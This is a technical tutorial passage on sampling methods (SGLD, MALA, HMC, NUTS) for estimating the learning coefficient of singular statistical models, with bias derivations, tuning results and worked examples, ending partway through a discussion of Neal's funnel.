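# Metropolis-adjusted Langevin and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for estimating the learning coefficient of singular models

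## What is being estimated, and where SGLD can go wrong

The learning coefficient measures how degenerate a statistical model's loss is around a minimum, meaning how much room there is to change the parameters while keeping the loss almost at that minimum. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models whose parameters the data cannot pin down uniquely. Neural networks are such models, and researchers use the learning coefficient to measure a trained network's complexity. They cannot calculate it for most networks, so they estimate it by drawing random parameters near the trained ones and averaging the loss. They usually draw these parameters with stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which needs little computation but samples a slightly different distribution from the intended one. The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA) and Hamiltonian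 Monte Carlo (HMC) need more computation, but their averages converge to the true averages of the intended distribution as the run grows longer, without any need to shrink the step size.

### Singular models and the volume law

A statistical model gives a probability distribution p(x|w) for each setting of its parameters w. It is regular if different parameters always give different distributions and its Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast the distribution changes as w moves in each direction, is positive definite everywhere. Any other model is singular. Neural networks violate both conditions. For example, if a hidden unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the function the network computes. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) lists normal mixtures, hidden Markov models and reduced rank regressions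 among other singular models.

Let L(w) be the population loss (the average negative log-likelihood over the true distribution of the data), let w* be a local minimum of it, and let V(δ) be the volume of the parameters near w* whose loss lies within δ of L(w*). In a regular model with d parameters the loss around w* is a quadratic bowl. Its width at height δ goes like √δ in every direction, so V(δ) goes like δ^(d/2). Singular models obey a more general law, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, state for a single minimum:

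V(δ) ≈ c · δ^λ · (−log δ)^(m−1) as δ → 0.

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, called "local" here because it is taken around one minimum, and the integer m is its multiplicity. A regular model has λ = d/2 and m = 1. A smaller λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly as the tolerance tightens, so the minimum is more degenerate.

Lau and colleagues illustrate this with two losses in two parameters. For w₁² + w₂², the region below δ is a disc of area πδ, so λ = 1, which is d/2. For w₁²w₂⁴, the region is a cross around the two axes. Where both parameters lie between −1 and 1, its area is 8δ^(1/4) − 4δ^(1/2), so λ = 1/4. At δ = 0.0001, the disc's area is about 0.0003 and the cross's is 0.76.

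The logarithm appears when two directions contribute equally. In the cross just described, the arm along w₂ = 0 is much wider than the other and alone determines the exponent. If the loss is instead w₁²w₂², the arms are equally wide and the area becomes 4√δ + 2√δ·log(1/δ), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Watanabe's general definition uses the same comparison after a change of coordinates that turns the loss into a product of powers. Each coordinate then has a ratio (h + 1)/2k, where 2k is its power in the loss and h is its power in the volume element. The smallest ratio is λ, and m is the number of coordinates that attain it together.

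### Why an average loss reveals λ

Measuring a volume directly in thousands of dimensions is infeasible, but estimating an average is feasible. Suppose we draw parameters at random with a probability that falls off as exp(−nβt), where t = L(w) − L(w*) is the excess loss. Each parameter near the minimum is more likely to be drawn than one with higher loss, but there are few parameters there, and how few depends on λ. When λ is larger, the volume shrinks faster toward the minimum, so fewer draws land close to it and the average excess loss is higher. If m = 1, the excess loss near the minimum follows a gamma distribution with shape λ and rate nβ. Its mean is λ/(nβ), so multiplying the average excess loss by nβ gives λ.

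In practice one has only n examples and their empirical loss L_n(w). The estimator of Lau and colleagues is

λ̂ = nβ · ( E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*) ), with β = 1/log n,

where the expectation runs over the localised tempered posterior,

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ·L_n(w) − (γ/2)·|w − w*|² ).

The inverse temperature β weakens the likelihood. The localisation strength γ controls a Gaussian pull toward the minimum w*, which keeps the draws near it.

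Watanabe's choice of β = 1/log n reduces the relative effect of noise in the data. At β = 1, a typical draw has a total excess loss n·t of about λ, and the random mismatch between nL_n and nL there is about √λ, the same order as the signal. Setting β = 1/log n raises the typical excess loss to about λ·log n and the mismatch to about √(λ·log n). The noise therefore shrinks relative to the signal as n grows, but slowly, at a rate of 1/√(log n).

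### The SGLD update and its two biases

Everything now depends on drawing from that posterior. Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh proposed SGLD in 2011 for posteriors over large datasets. Each step moves the parameters a little way down an estimated gradient and adds Gaussian noise:

w_{t+1} = w_t − (ε/2)·[ (nβ/b)·Σ ∇ℓ_i(w_t) + γ(w_t − w*) ] + √ε·η_t.

Here the sum runs over a random minibatch of b examples, ℓ_i is the negative log-likelihood of example i, η_t is a standard normal vector, and the step size ε is the variance of the added noise. If the gradient used all the data and ε were infinitesimal, the long-run distribution would be exactly the posterior above. SGLD instead uses minibatch gradients and a nonzero step size, and each introduces its own bias.

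A single direction in which the negative log of the posterior is a quadratic, κw²/2, shows both of them. The correct distribution there is normal with variance 1/κ. With the full-data gradient, the update is

w_{t+1} = (1 − εκ/2)·w_t + √ε·η_t.

In the long run the variance v no longer changes from step to step, so v = (1 − εκ/2)²·v + ε. Solving for v gives

v = 1 / ( κ(1 − εκ/4) ).

This exceeds 1/κ at every positive step size. If γ is negligible, the direction should contribute 1/2 to λ̂, but it contributes 1/2 divided by (1 − εκ/4). At εκ = 0.4 that is 0.556, about 11% too high. At εκ = 4 the variance is infinite and the chain diverges. Chok (2026) derives the same result for a unit Gaussian in *From Continuous Dynamics to Practical Gradient-Based Samplers*, where the step size is defined as ε/2. In many dimensions, every direction uses the same step size, so the sharpest direction limits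 how large it can be. *Sampling as optimization in the space of measures* (2018) gives a condition for a Gaussian target that, in the notation used here, requires ε to be less than four times the smallest variance.

Now let the minibatch add noise of variance s² to the gradient. The update multiplies this noise by ε/2, so the balance gains a term ε²s²/4, and

v = (1 + εs²/4) / ( κ(1 − εκ/4) ).

Vollmer, Zygalakis and Teh (2015), in *Exploration of the (Non-)asymptotic Bias and Variance of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, obtained this formula in different notation for the posterior of a Gaussian mean. Both biases increase the variance, which raises λ̂.

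Which of them is larger? The minibatch gradient has variance s² = (nβ)²/b times the variance of one example's gradient. In a regular model whose assumptions about the data are right, that single-example variance equals the curvature of the loss (a standard identity for likelihoods), and s²/κ comes to nβ/b. With 100,000 examples and minibatches of 500 this ratio is about 17, so to first order the minibatch bias is seventeen times the step-size bias. The contribution of one direction, which should be 0.5, is then:

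| εκ | Full-data gradient | Minibatches of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.501 | 0.523 |
| 0.04 | 0.505 | 0.593 |
| 0.1 | 0.513 | 0.736 |
| 0.4 | 0.556 | 1.521 |

A step that seems safe on the full data can therefore be much too large for minibatches. But the ratio depends heavily on the noise in the data. If the model fits every label exactly, the single-example gradients all vanish at w*, and the values in the last column fall back toward those in the middle one.

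This split also occurs beyond quadratics. *Stochastic Gradient Leimkuhler-Matthews Integrator with Second Order Discretization Error* (2026) proves that the leading bias of SGLD, which is proportional to the step size, has one part that comes from the covariance of the gradient noise and another that remains at every batch size. Larger batches remove only the first part. Vollmer and colleagues altered the injected noise to cancel the gradient-noise part to first order, which leaves the other part in place. Decreasing the step size toward zero during the run removes both, but *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation* (2026) points out that the chain then explores more and more slowly.

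### Three separate errors

Chok divides sampler problems into four kinds: a chain that has not yet settled, too few independent draws, a long-run distribution that differs from the target, and numerical instability. All four concern how well the sampler draws from a given target. An estimate of λ can also be wrong because even perfect sampling from the target would not give λ. The errors here fall under three headings: estimator error, sampler bias and Monte Carlo error.

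Estimator error is the gap between λ and the value that λ̂ would take if the expectation were exact. Part of it is the luck of the dataset. Watanabe's main theorem, divided through by log n, gives

λ̂ = λ + U_n·√( λ/(2 log n) ) + terms of order 1/log n,

where L_n(w*) is the empirical loss at a minimum of the population loss and U_n is a random variable with mean zero. Its variance is below 1 if the model can represent the truth. For λ = 1 and n = 100,000, λ̂ could thus vary from one dataset to another with a standard deviation of up to 0.2. More data helps very little, since squaring the size of the dataset only divides this figure by √2. (In regular models, and in some singular ones, U_n is zero.)

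The multiplicity m adds a smaller error. The log marginal likelihood, which could in principle also be used to estimate λ, has a term (m − 1)·log log n. *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) shows that the expected average loss has no such term, so multiplicity affects λ̂ less. λ̂ is still too low by roughly (m − 1)/log(nβ), which is about 0.1 when m = 2 and n = 100,000.

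The localisation strength matters too. In a direction where L_n has curvature h, the Gaussian pull reduces the contribution from 1/2 to

(1/2) · nβh/(nβh + γ).

At n = 100,000 and γ = 1, a direction with h = 0.001 still contributes 0.45, but one with h = 0.00001 contributes only 0.04, so it looks nearly flat. For a fixed γ, this underestimate vanishes as n grows, at least on a quadratic. Whether it also vanishes for singular models is an open question. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the Gaussian pull does not change λ under suitable conditions on γ, but they leave those conditions to later work. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) acknowledge in *From Global to Local* that Watanabe's theorem assumes a bounded region of parameters, which a Gaussian does not provide.

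Another easily overlooked source of estimator error is that w* is in practice a trained parameter, which minimises L_n rather than L. Its empirical loss is therefore a little too low, and λ̂ comes out a little higher. Watanabe warns that this gap is much larger in singular models than in regular ones. Lau and colleagues used a trained parameter anyway and saw no ill effect in deep linear networks (stacks of weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them, whose λ is known from theory). This result is less reassuring than it seems, because they generated the labels from the true network with almost no noise, so the true parameters already fitted every example and there was nothing to overfit.

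Sampler bias is the gap between an exact expectation and the value to which the sampler's averages converge. For SGLD, it consists of the step-size and minibatch effects above. It can be calculated for a quadratic, as in the table, but no formula is known for a singular posterior. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) lists the size of the bias in SGLD-based estimates of λ as an open problem. Even the loss w₁²w₂⁴ shows the difficulty. Its curvature in the w₁ direction is proportional to w₂⁴, so doubling w₂ multiplies the curvature by sixteen. A step size that gives εκ = 0.4 at one point then gives εκ = 6.4 at the other, well past the limit of 4, so no single entry of the table describes a chain that visits both.

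Unadjusted Langevin steps are known to diverge if the gradient grows faster than linearly far from the minimum. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so Hitchcock and Hoogland conclude that the standard guarantees for SGLD do not apply once N exceeds 1. SGLD still often gives good estimates for these networks, which they regard as unexplained. When they estimated λ for parts of a small language model, they also found that too large a step could make SGLD give plausible but inaccurate values with no obvious warning sign.

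Monte Carlo error arises because the run is finite. Part of it is random scatter. On the quadratic, successive positions have correlation 1 − εκ/2, so T steps estimate the mean loss about as precisely as T·εκ/2 independent draws. With εκ = 0.04, a run of 10,000 steps is equivalent to about 200 draws, and the contribution of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.05, ten times the step-size bias at that setting. Shrinking the step reduces the bias but increases the scatter. Vollmer and colleagues bound the mean squared error by a constant times (ε² + 1/(Tε)), which is smallest when ε is proportional to T^(−1/3).

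The other part of Monte Carlo error lowers the estimate. The chain starts at w*, where the excess loss is zero, and the loss takes time to rise to its long-run level. A direction with εκ = 0.0004 has reached only a third of its final variance after 1,000 steps, so an average over those steps is far too low. Lau and colleagues discarded the first 90% of each chain in their deep linear network experiments for this reason, and they warn that even a slow upward slope in the remaining loss values can mean a serious underestimate. Sampler bias on the quadratic raises λ̂ and a slow start lowers it, so the two errors can cancel. An SGLD estimate may therefore match a known value even when the step is too large for the sharp directions and the run is too short for the flat ones.

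A Metropolis correction accepts or rejects each proposed step so as to preserve the target distribution exactly. This addresses sampler bias but not the other two sources of error. On the quadratic at εκ = 0.4, a corrected chain that uses the full data converges to 0.5, while SGLD with minibatches of 500 converges to 1.521. If γ is too strong, the corrected chain still converges to a value that is too low. It also needs enough steps to converge, and rejections can increase that number because the chain stays in place after each one.

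## How MALA, HMC and NUTS sample the posterior

MALA, HMC and the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS, a version of HMC that sets one of its own tuning parameters) all work with the negative logarithm of the localised tempered posterior,

U(w) = nβ·L_n(w) + (γ/2)·|w − w*|²,

so that the target density π(w) is proportional to exp(−U(w)). Its normalising constant is unknown, but this doesn't matter because the samplers only compare densities at different points. Each of them uses the gradient of U to propose new parameters, and then a random test, computed on the full data, to decide where the chain goes next. They differ mainly in how far a proposal travels.

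### MALA: a Langevin step and a test

From its current position w, MALA proposes

w' = w − (ε/2)·∇U(w) + √ε·η,

where η is a standard normal vector. This is the SGLD update with the full dataset in place of the minibatch. The proposal therefore has a normal distribution around w − (ε/2)∇U(w), and the forward proposal density is

q(w'|w) ∝ exp( −|w' − w + (ε/2)∇U(w)|² / (2ε) ).

The backward density q(w|w') describes the return trip: how likely a step from w' would be to propose w. It has the same formula with w and w' exchanged, so it needs the gradient at w'. MALA accepts the proposal with probability

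a(w, w') = min( 1, π(w')·q(w|w') / (π(w)·q(w'|w)) ).

The program draws a uniform random number between 0 and 1, and the chain moves to w' if the number is below a. Otherwise the chain stays at w, and w enters the average loss again. Leaving out these repeats would bias the estimate.

Why does this rule preserve the target? Suppose the chain's position already has distribution π. The rate of moves from w to w' is then π(w)·q(w'|w)·a(w, w'), which simplifies to

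min( π(w)·q(w'|w), π(w')·q(w|w') ).

Exchanging w and w' leaves this expression unchanged, so moves from w to w' are as frequent as moves from w' to w, a property called detailed balance. Every region therefore gains as much probability as it loses, and if the current position has distribution π, the next one does too. The argument holds for any ε, so the step size affects how fast the chain converges but not what it converges to. Without the test, the chain can drift away and never return on some targets, however small the step, as Roberts and Rosenthal (1995) note in *Optimal scaling of discrete approximations to Langevin diffusions*.

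A quartic loss in one parameter, w⁴, shows the test at work. Its learning coefficient is 1/4. To keep the arithmetic short, let γ = 0 and measure w in units that make nβ equal to 1, so that U(w) = w⁴ and the gradient is 4w³. With ε = 0.25 and the chain at w = 1, the gradient is 4 and the proposal is centred at 1 − 0.125·4 = 0.5. The noise then adds 0.5·η. Three possible draws of η give:

| η | w' | U(w') | Forward exponent | Backward exponent | Acceptance probability |
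|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.410 | 0.180 | 0.416 | 1 |
| −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 2.000 | 0.607 |
| 1.6 | 1.3 | 2.856 | 1.280 | 1.275 | 0.157 |

The exponents are the squared distances in the proposal densities, divided by 2ε. In the last row, the logarithm of the ratio is (1 + 1.280) − (2.856 + 1.275) = −1.851, and exp(−1.851) = 0.157. If the uniform number is 0.62, MALA rejects the proposal because 0.62 is greater than 0.157, and the chain stays at 1.

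In the middle row, MALA accepts the proposal only 61% of the time, even though the proposal is the minimum itself. The gradient is zero at the minimum, so a step from there back to w = 1 would need a noise draw of two standard deviations, while the step from w = 1 to the minimum needed only one. The backward density corrects for this imbalance.

For small steps, a program that leaves out the proposal densities and tests only π(w')/π(w) samples exp(−2U) instead of exp(−U), which halves λ̂. The acceptance test alone moves the chain downhill by (ε/2)∇U on average, and the gradient term in the proposal moves it by the same amount again. A run on a quadratic loss, where λ̂ should be d/2, will expose this mistake.

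### HMC: longer proposals from simulated motion

MALA draws fresh noise at every step, so successive moves have no common direction and the chain explores by a random walk. HMC avoids this by giving the parameters a momentum that persists over many steps. Neal (2011), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, compares the motion to a frictionless puck sliding over a surface whose height is U.

An iteration begins by drawing a momentum vector p, with one component per parameter, from a normal distribution. Its covariance M is the mass matrix, which for now is the identity. The total energy is

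H(w, p) = U(w) + |p|²/2.

HMC then simulates the motion with K leapfrog steps of length h. Each consists of three updates:

p ← p − (h/2)·∇U(w)
w ← w + h·p
p ← p − (h/2)·∇U(w)

The last gradient of one step serves as the first gradient of the next, so K steps cost about K gradient evaluations. HMC accepts the end point (w', p') with probability

min( 1, exp( H(w, p) − H(w', p') ) ).

If it rejects, the chain stays at w. In either case it discards the momentum and draws a new one for the next iteration.

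Exact motion would conserve the energy, so HMC would accept every proposal. The leapfrog steps conserve it only approximately, but they keep two other properties of the exact motion. They are reversible, so flipping the sign of the final momentum and running the same number of steps leads back to the start. They also preserve volume, because each update shifts one set of variables by an amount that depends only on the other set. Neal's proof of detailed balance uses both properties. A small cell of positions and momenta maps to a cell of equal volume, and the reversed trajectory maps it back. The flow between the two cells is proportional to the smaller of their two values of exp(−H), so it is the same in both directions.

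On the quartic with h = 0.2, an HMC trajectory that starts at w = 1 with p = 0.6 reaches w = 0.04 after five leapfrog steps. The energy error is only −0.011, and because it is negative, HMC is certain to accept. A Langevin step with the same h moves about 0.2 in a random direction. Since random moves partly cancel, covering the same distance takes roughly 25 Langevin steps.

With K = 1, HMC is MALA. Combining the first two updates gives

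w' = w − (h²/2)·∇U(w) + h·p,

which is the Langevin proposal with ε = h² and η = p. The acceptance probabilities agree as well. The forward density is proportional to exp(−|p|²/2). Substituting the leapfrog formulas into the backward density gives exp(−|p'|²/2), so the ratio in MALA's test equals exp(H(w, p) − H(w', p')). The exponents in the table above are therefore kinetic energies. In the last row p starts at 1.6 and ends at 1.6 − 0.25·(4 + 8.788) = −1.597, and half the square of that is 1.275. Beskos, Pillai and colleagues (2010), in *Optimal tuning of the Hybrid Monte-Carlo Algorithm*, also describe MALA as this one-step case.

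The energy error is easy to calculate for a quadratic direction with curvature κ. There the leapfrog steps exactly conserve a slightly different energy,

p²/2 + (1 − h²κ/4)·κw²/2.

The error in H after any number of steps is therefore h²κ/4 times the change in κw²/2. It does not accumulate along the trajectory, so HMC can take many steps and still accept most proposals. Only the accept-reject test removes the step-size bias. Without it, HMC would have the same bias as the unadjusted Langevin chain, however long its trajectories. The step size also has the same limit as in that chain, with h²κ in place of εκ.

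### What longer trajectories gain, and how long they should be

The sharpest direction limits the step size, while the flattest determines how far the chain has to travel. In a nearly degenerate model, the posterior is much wider in the flattest direction than in the sharpest. For example, if n = 100,000, γ = 1, and the loss has curvature 1 in the sharpest direction and practically zero in the flattest, the curvature of U ranges from about 8,687 down to 1, which makes the posterior 93 times wider in the flattest direction. If h² times the largest curvature is 1, MALA needs about 17,000 steps for one independent value of the loss in the flattest direction. HMC needs a quarter of an oscillation there, or about 146 leapfrog steps. In general, the number of steps grows with the square of the ratio of widths for MALA, but only in proportion to the ratio for HMC.

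Neal measured a similar gain for HMC over random-walk Metropolis, which proposes random moves without using the gradient. His target was a 100-parameter normal distribution with standard deviations from 0.01 to 1. With 150 leapfrog steps per trajectory and the same total computation, HMC's errors in most of the estimated means were about ten times smaller.

A trajectory can also be too long. If the quartic trajectory above continues for another five steps, it ends at w = −1.03. It has crossed the whole distribution, but U has only changed from 1 to 1.11, so the move adds almost no information about the average loss. The same happens in any quadratic direction after half an oscillation, when w has become −w. A plot of the parameters would suggest excellent mixing even though the loss barely changed, so the series to check for λ̂ is the loss. For the same reason, Hoffman and Gelman (2011),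 in *The No-U-Turn Sampler*, measured efficiency on the parameters' variances as well as their means.

Neal's remedy is to vary the step size h or the number of steps randomly between trajectories. In his 100-parameter example, he varied h by up to 20% either way. When he fixed h at 0.013, the variables with standard deviations near 0.31 and 0.62 hardly changed in absolute value, because 150 steps took them through nearly one full oscillation and nearly half of one, respectively. The random choice should happen only once per trajectory, because changing h at every leapfrog step would make the energy error accumulate.

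### NUTS: choosing the trajectory length automatically

Hoffman and Gelman designed NUTS so that the user does not have to choose K. Simply running the trajectory until it starts to turn back would break reversibility, because a trajectory run backwards from the end point might stop somewhere other than the starting point.

NUTS instead extends the trajectory by repeated doubling. It takes one leapfrog step, then two more, then four, and so on, choosing at random before each doubling whether to extend forward or backward. After j doublings the trajectory has 2^j points. Starting from any of them, random choices of direction would produce the same trajectory with probability 2^(−j), and NUTS relies on this symmetry in place of simple reversibility.

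Let w⁻, p⁻ be the position and momentum at the backward end and w⁺, p⁺ those at the forward end. Doubling stops when

(w⁺ − w⁻)·p⁺ < 0 or (w⁺ − w⁻)·p⁻ < 0,

which means that continuing from one of the ends would bring the two closer together. NUTS applies the same check to the smaller blocks that make up the trajectory. If a block within the newest half fails, it discards that entire half, because a start from there would have stopped too early to build the full trajectory. It also stops if the energy error passes a very large limit, for which Hoffman and Gelman suggest 1,000. Such a divergence is a warning about the posterior's shape as well as a reason to stop.

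NUTS picks the next position from the remaining points, without a single accept-or-reject test at the end. At the start of the iteration, it draws a threshold uniformly between 0 and exp(−H) of the starting point. Only points where exp(−H) is at least the threshold qualify. The simplest version picks one of these points uniformly. Hoffman and Gelman's more efficient version favours points in newer halves, which tend to be further away, and stores only about j positions instead of 2^j.

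NUTS can choose a point anywhere along the trajectory, so it does not keep landing half an oscillation away as a badly tuned HMC does. But an iteration can take many gradient evaluations, and the number varies with the posterior. On a strongly correlated normal distribution with 250 parameters, 2,000 iterations took about a million gradient evaluations, or about 500 each.

### Setting the step size and the mass matrix

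NUTS still needs a step size, and Hoffman and Gelman set it by aiming for a chosen average acceptance probability. They first double or halve h until the acceptance probability of a single leapfrog step crosses 0.5. They then adjust h after every iteration. If A is the target and a_i the acceptance probability at iteration i, the next value is

log h_(t+1) = μ − ( √t / (0.05·(t + 10)) ) · Σ_(i≤t) (A − a_i),

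where μ is the logarithm of ten times the initial step size. When acceptance has been too low, the sum is positive and h falls. The final step size comes from an average of log h that gives more weight to later iterations. The same method works for ordinary HMC. NUTS has no single test, so there a_i is an average over the points that the last doubling added.

This adjustment should happen during a warm-up period, after which h stays fixed and the warm-up draws are discarded, because the detailed-balance argument does not apply while h depends on the chain's past. Hoffman and Gelman used 1,000 warm-up iterations, and h settled within a few hundred on three of their four test problems. On the fourth, which had 3,001 parameters, the chain took longer to reach the typical region. HMC worked best with a target near 0.65 and NUTS with one near 0.6, though NUTS did about as well with any target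 from 0.45 to 0.65.

The mass matrix M can compensate for the posterior being wider in some directions than in others. With a general M, the kinetic energy is pᵀM⁻¹p/2 and the position update becomes w ← w + h·M⁻¹p. If M⁻¹ is close to the posterior's covariance matrix, the sampler moves as though every direction had width 1, and a few leapfrog steps may be enough. Neal shows that using M is equivalent to a linear change of parameters. MALA can use the same matrix by multiplying its gradient by M⁻¹ and drawing its noise with covariance εM⁻¹.

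A diagonal M adds almost no computation, but it corrects only the scales of individual parameters and ignores correlations between them. A full matrix for 10,000 parameters has 100 million entries, and estimating it would take far more draws than most runs provide. The widths of a singular posterior also change from place to place. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, the right scale for w₁ depends on w₂, so no constant matrix can be right everywhere. Hoffman and Gelman mention a variant of HMC in which M depends on the position, but the computation it requires can grow with the cube of the number of parameters.

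### The classical tuning results

The energy error for a standard normal target shows how the step size h should change with the number of parameters d. Each parameter contributes an error of (h²/8)·(w'² − w²). A single leapfrog step moves w by about h·p, so the standard deviation of this error is h³/4. After a quarter of an oscillation, w' is independent of w, and the standard deviation is h²/4. The errors from different parameters are independent, so the standard deviation s of their sum is √d times the figure for one parameter. The average acceptance probability is then about 2Φ(−s/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

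To keep s constant as d grows, h must fall as d^(−1/6) for MALA, so ε falls as d^(−1/3), and h must fall as d^(−1/4) for HMC. The number of steps needed to cross the distribution therefore grows as d^(1/3) for MALA and d^(1/4) for HMC. Roberts and Rosenthal proved the MALA result, and Beskos and colleagues proved the HMC result, both for a much wider class of targets with independent and identically distributed parameters.

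The same formula gives the best acceptance rates. A larger step covers more ground but fails the test more often. For MALA the product of ε and the acceptance probability is largest at an acceptance of 0.574, and for HMC the product of h and the acceptance probability is largest at 0.651. These values do not depend on which distribution the independent parameters have. On a standard normal, they correspond to the following settings:

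| Parameters | MALA: ε | MALA: steps per independent draw | HMC: h | HMC: steps per independent draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.27 | 7 | 0.34 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.027 | 74 | 0.060 | 26 |

The counts leave out rejections. High dimension alone gives HMC only a modest advantage, even at a million parameters. The advantage is much larger when some directions are far wider than others, as in the earlier example, where HMC takes 146 steps instead of 17,000.

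The exact acceptance rate matters little, since Roberts and Rosenthal found that MALA remains fairly efficient between about 0.4 and 0.8. For HMC, Beskos and colleagues expected the best rate to be somewhat above 0.651 at any finite dimension, and their simulations with 100,000 independent normal variables agreed. *Optimal scaling and diffusion limits for the Langevin algorithm in high dimensions* (2011) proves that 0.574 remains optimal for MALA on one class of targets whose parameters are not independent, although *General state space Markov chains and MCMC algorithms* lists how widely these results hold as an open problem.

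### Why a singular posterior breaks the assumptions

The proofs assume a product of identical one-parameter distributions, and a singular posterior is usually very different. In w₁²w₂⁴ the parameters interact, and rotating the axes does not separate them. Even when parameters are independent, the usual rates can fail if their widths differ. *Optimal scaling of MCMC algorithms* (2026) finds that when the i-th parameter has width proportional to 1/i^s, MALA's h must fall as d^(−s−1/6). With s = 1, going from 100 to 1,000 parameters shrinks h by a factor of about 15, compared with 1.5 when all widths are equal.

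The proofs also limit how steep the target can be. Roberts and Rosenthal require a gradient that changes at a bounded rate, and Beskos and colleagues require U to grow at most quadratically. The quartic w⁴ violates both conditions, as do linear networks with two or more layers. Beskos and colleagues warn that with faster growth, leapfrog steps of any fixed size are unstable if the trajectory starts far enough out. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, also have kinks in their loss. Roberts and Rosenthal's simulations of targets whose gradients jump in this way suggested an optimal acceptance rate below 0.574.

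A third assumption is that the chain starts from a typical draw. Estimates of λ start at w*, which is far from typical in high dimensions because nearly all the volume lies further out. On the 1,000-parameter normal, a Langevin step from the minimum has an energy error of about ε²d/8. At the supposedly optimal ε = 0.27, this is about 9, so MALA accepts roughly one proposal in 10,000. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) describes a calculation by Christensen and colleagues that gives the same scaling, with ε having to fall as d^(−1/2) near the mode instead of d^(−1/3). HMC has the same problem. At h = 0.34, a quarter-oscillation trajectory from the minimum has an energy error of about 14.

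A chain that stays at w* may thus have a step size that would be fine later on. Starting with a smaller step and adapting it as the loss rises solves the problem on a normal target. But according to *Optimal scaling for the transient phase of Metropolis Hastings algorithms* (2012), practical advice is difficult to derive in general because the best scaling for MALA before it settles depends on the chain's current position. The safest course is to continue the warm-up until the loss has levelled off before fixing the step size.

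The most serious problem for singular models is that the largest stable step can differ between regions. Neal explains that if a step suits a wide region but is unstable in a narrow one, the chain may never enter the narrow region, even if that region holds much of the probability. The acceptance rate would then look excellent, but the average loss would be wrong. Acceptance rates of 0.574 and 0.651 are reasonable starting points for tuning on a singular posterior, but reaching them is therefore not evidence that the chain has sampled it well.

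### Choosing between them

| | MALA | HMC | NUTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | ε | h and K | target acceptance rate |
| Gradients per iteration | 1 | K | varies, sometimes hundreds |
| Steps to cross a flat direction | grow with the square of the width ratio | grow with the width ratio | grow with the width ratio |

All three can also use a mass matrix.

For a model with up to a few dozen parameters, NUTS is a good first choice. Gradients take little compute at that size, and NUTS automatically sets the trajectory length, which is the hardest setting to guess. In Hoffman and Gelman's tests, the best length for HMC varied about a hundredfold between problems. NUTS matched the best-tuned HMC on two of the four problems and was about three times as efficient on the other two, not counting the runs needed to tune HMC. MALA is still useful at this size as a simple check on NUTS, because two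 samplers that are exact in the limit should agree on the average loss.

The choice between HMC and NUTS is less clear with thousands of parameters. Hoffman and Gelman's largest problem had 3,001 parameters, but none of their targets was a neural network. When every gradient requires a pass over a large dataset, the varying length of NUTS trajectories is inconvenient. If several chains run together on one processor, each iteration takes as long as the longest trajectory. HMC does a fixed amount of computation per iteration, which keeps the chains in step. A short NUTS run can indicate a suitable trajectory length, which HMC can use with some random variation.

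MALA is the easiest to add to existing SGLD code, and its acceptance probability can also be used to check an SGLD step size, but it samples flat directions slowly. Raising γ from 1 to 100 in the earlier example reduces the number of Langevin steps needed for an independent value there from 17,000 to about 180, while HMC would need about 15. The stronger pull also lowers λ̂. At γ = 100, a direction in which the loss has curvature 0.001 contributes only 0.04 instead of 0.5.

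## A two-parameter singular posterior worked through

A very small network shows what a singular posterior asks of a sampler. It has one input, one hidden unit, one output and no nonlinearity, so it predicts y = w₁w₂x. Suppose the true output is pure noise with variance 1/2 and the inputs have mean square 1. The excess loss is then

L = w₁²w₂²,

with λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Every point on either axis is a minimum, and the two lines of minima cross at the origin. This loss is simple enough that the correct answer has a formula. The figures for it below come from direct calculation, not from a published experiment.

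Let w* be the origin and γ = 1. To leave the luck of the dataset aside, let L_n equal L. The negative log of the posterior is then

U(w) = nβ·w₁²w₂² + (w₁² + w₂²)/2.

Most of the figures use nβ = 1,000, which corresponds to about 9,100 examples when β = 1/log n.

### Four narrow arms

For fixed w₂, U is quadratic in w₁ with curvature κ = γ + 2nβw₂². So w₁ has a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√κ, which shrinks as w₂ moves away from zero. Integrating over w₁ gives the marginal density of w₂, which is proportional to exp(−γw₂²/2)/√κ.

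| Size of w₂ | Curvature κ | Standard deviation of w₁ | Largest stable leapfrog step | Probability of a larger w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 21 | 0.218 | 0.436 | 52% |
| 0.25 | 126 | 0.089 | 0.178 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 501 | 0.045 | 0.089 | 18% |
| 1 | 2,001 | 0.022 | 0.045 | 6% |
| 2 | 8,001 | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.5% |

Swapping w₁ and w₂ leaves the loss unchanged, so the posterior is a cross with four arms that narrow toward their tips. About 18% of the probability has |w₂| above 0.5, another 18% has |w₁| above 0.5, and practically none has both. Over a third of the posterior therefore lies in the outer arms, where one parameter has a standard deviation below 0.045.

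Between about 0.02 and 1, the density of |w₂| is close to proportional to 1/|w₂|, so log|w₂| is nearly uniform from −3.8 to 0. Each halving of |w₂| in this range covers roughly 15% of the probability.

### The same shape as Neal's funnel

Statisticians test samplers on Neal's funnel, a distribution with a similar shape that Neal introduced in 2003. *Geometric Ergodicity in Modified Variations of Riemannian Manifold and Lagrangian Monte Carlo* (2023) uses a version in which a variable v is normal with mean 0 and variance 9, and each of the other variables, given v, is normal with variance e^v. The other variables spread over the funnel's wide mouth when v is large and narrow to its thin neck when v is very negative.

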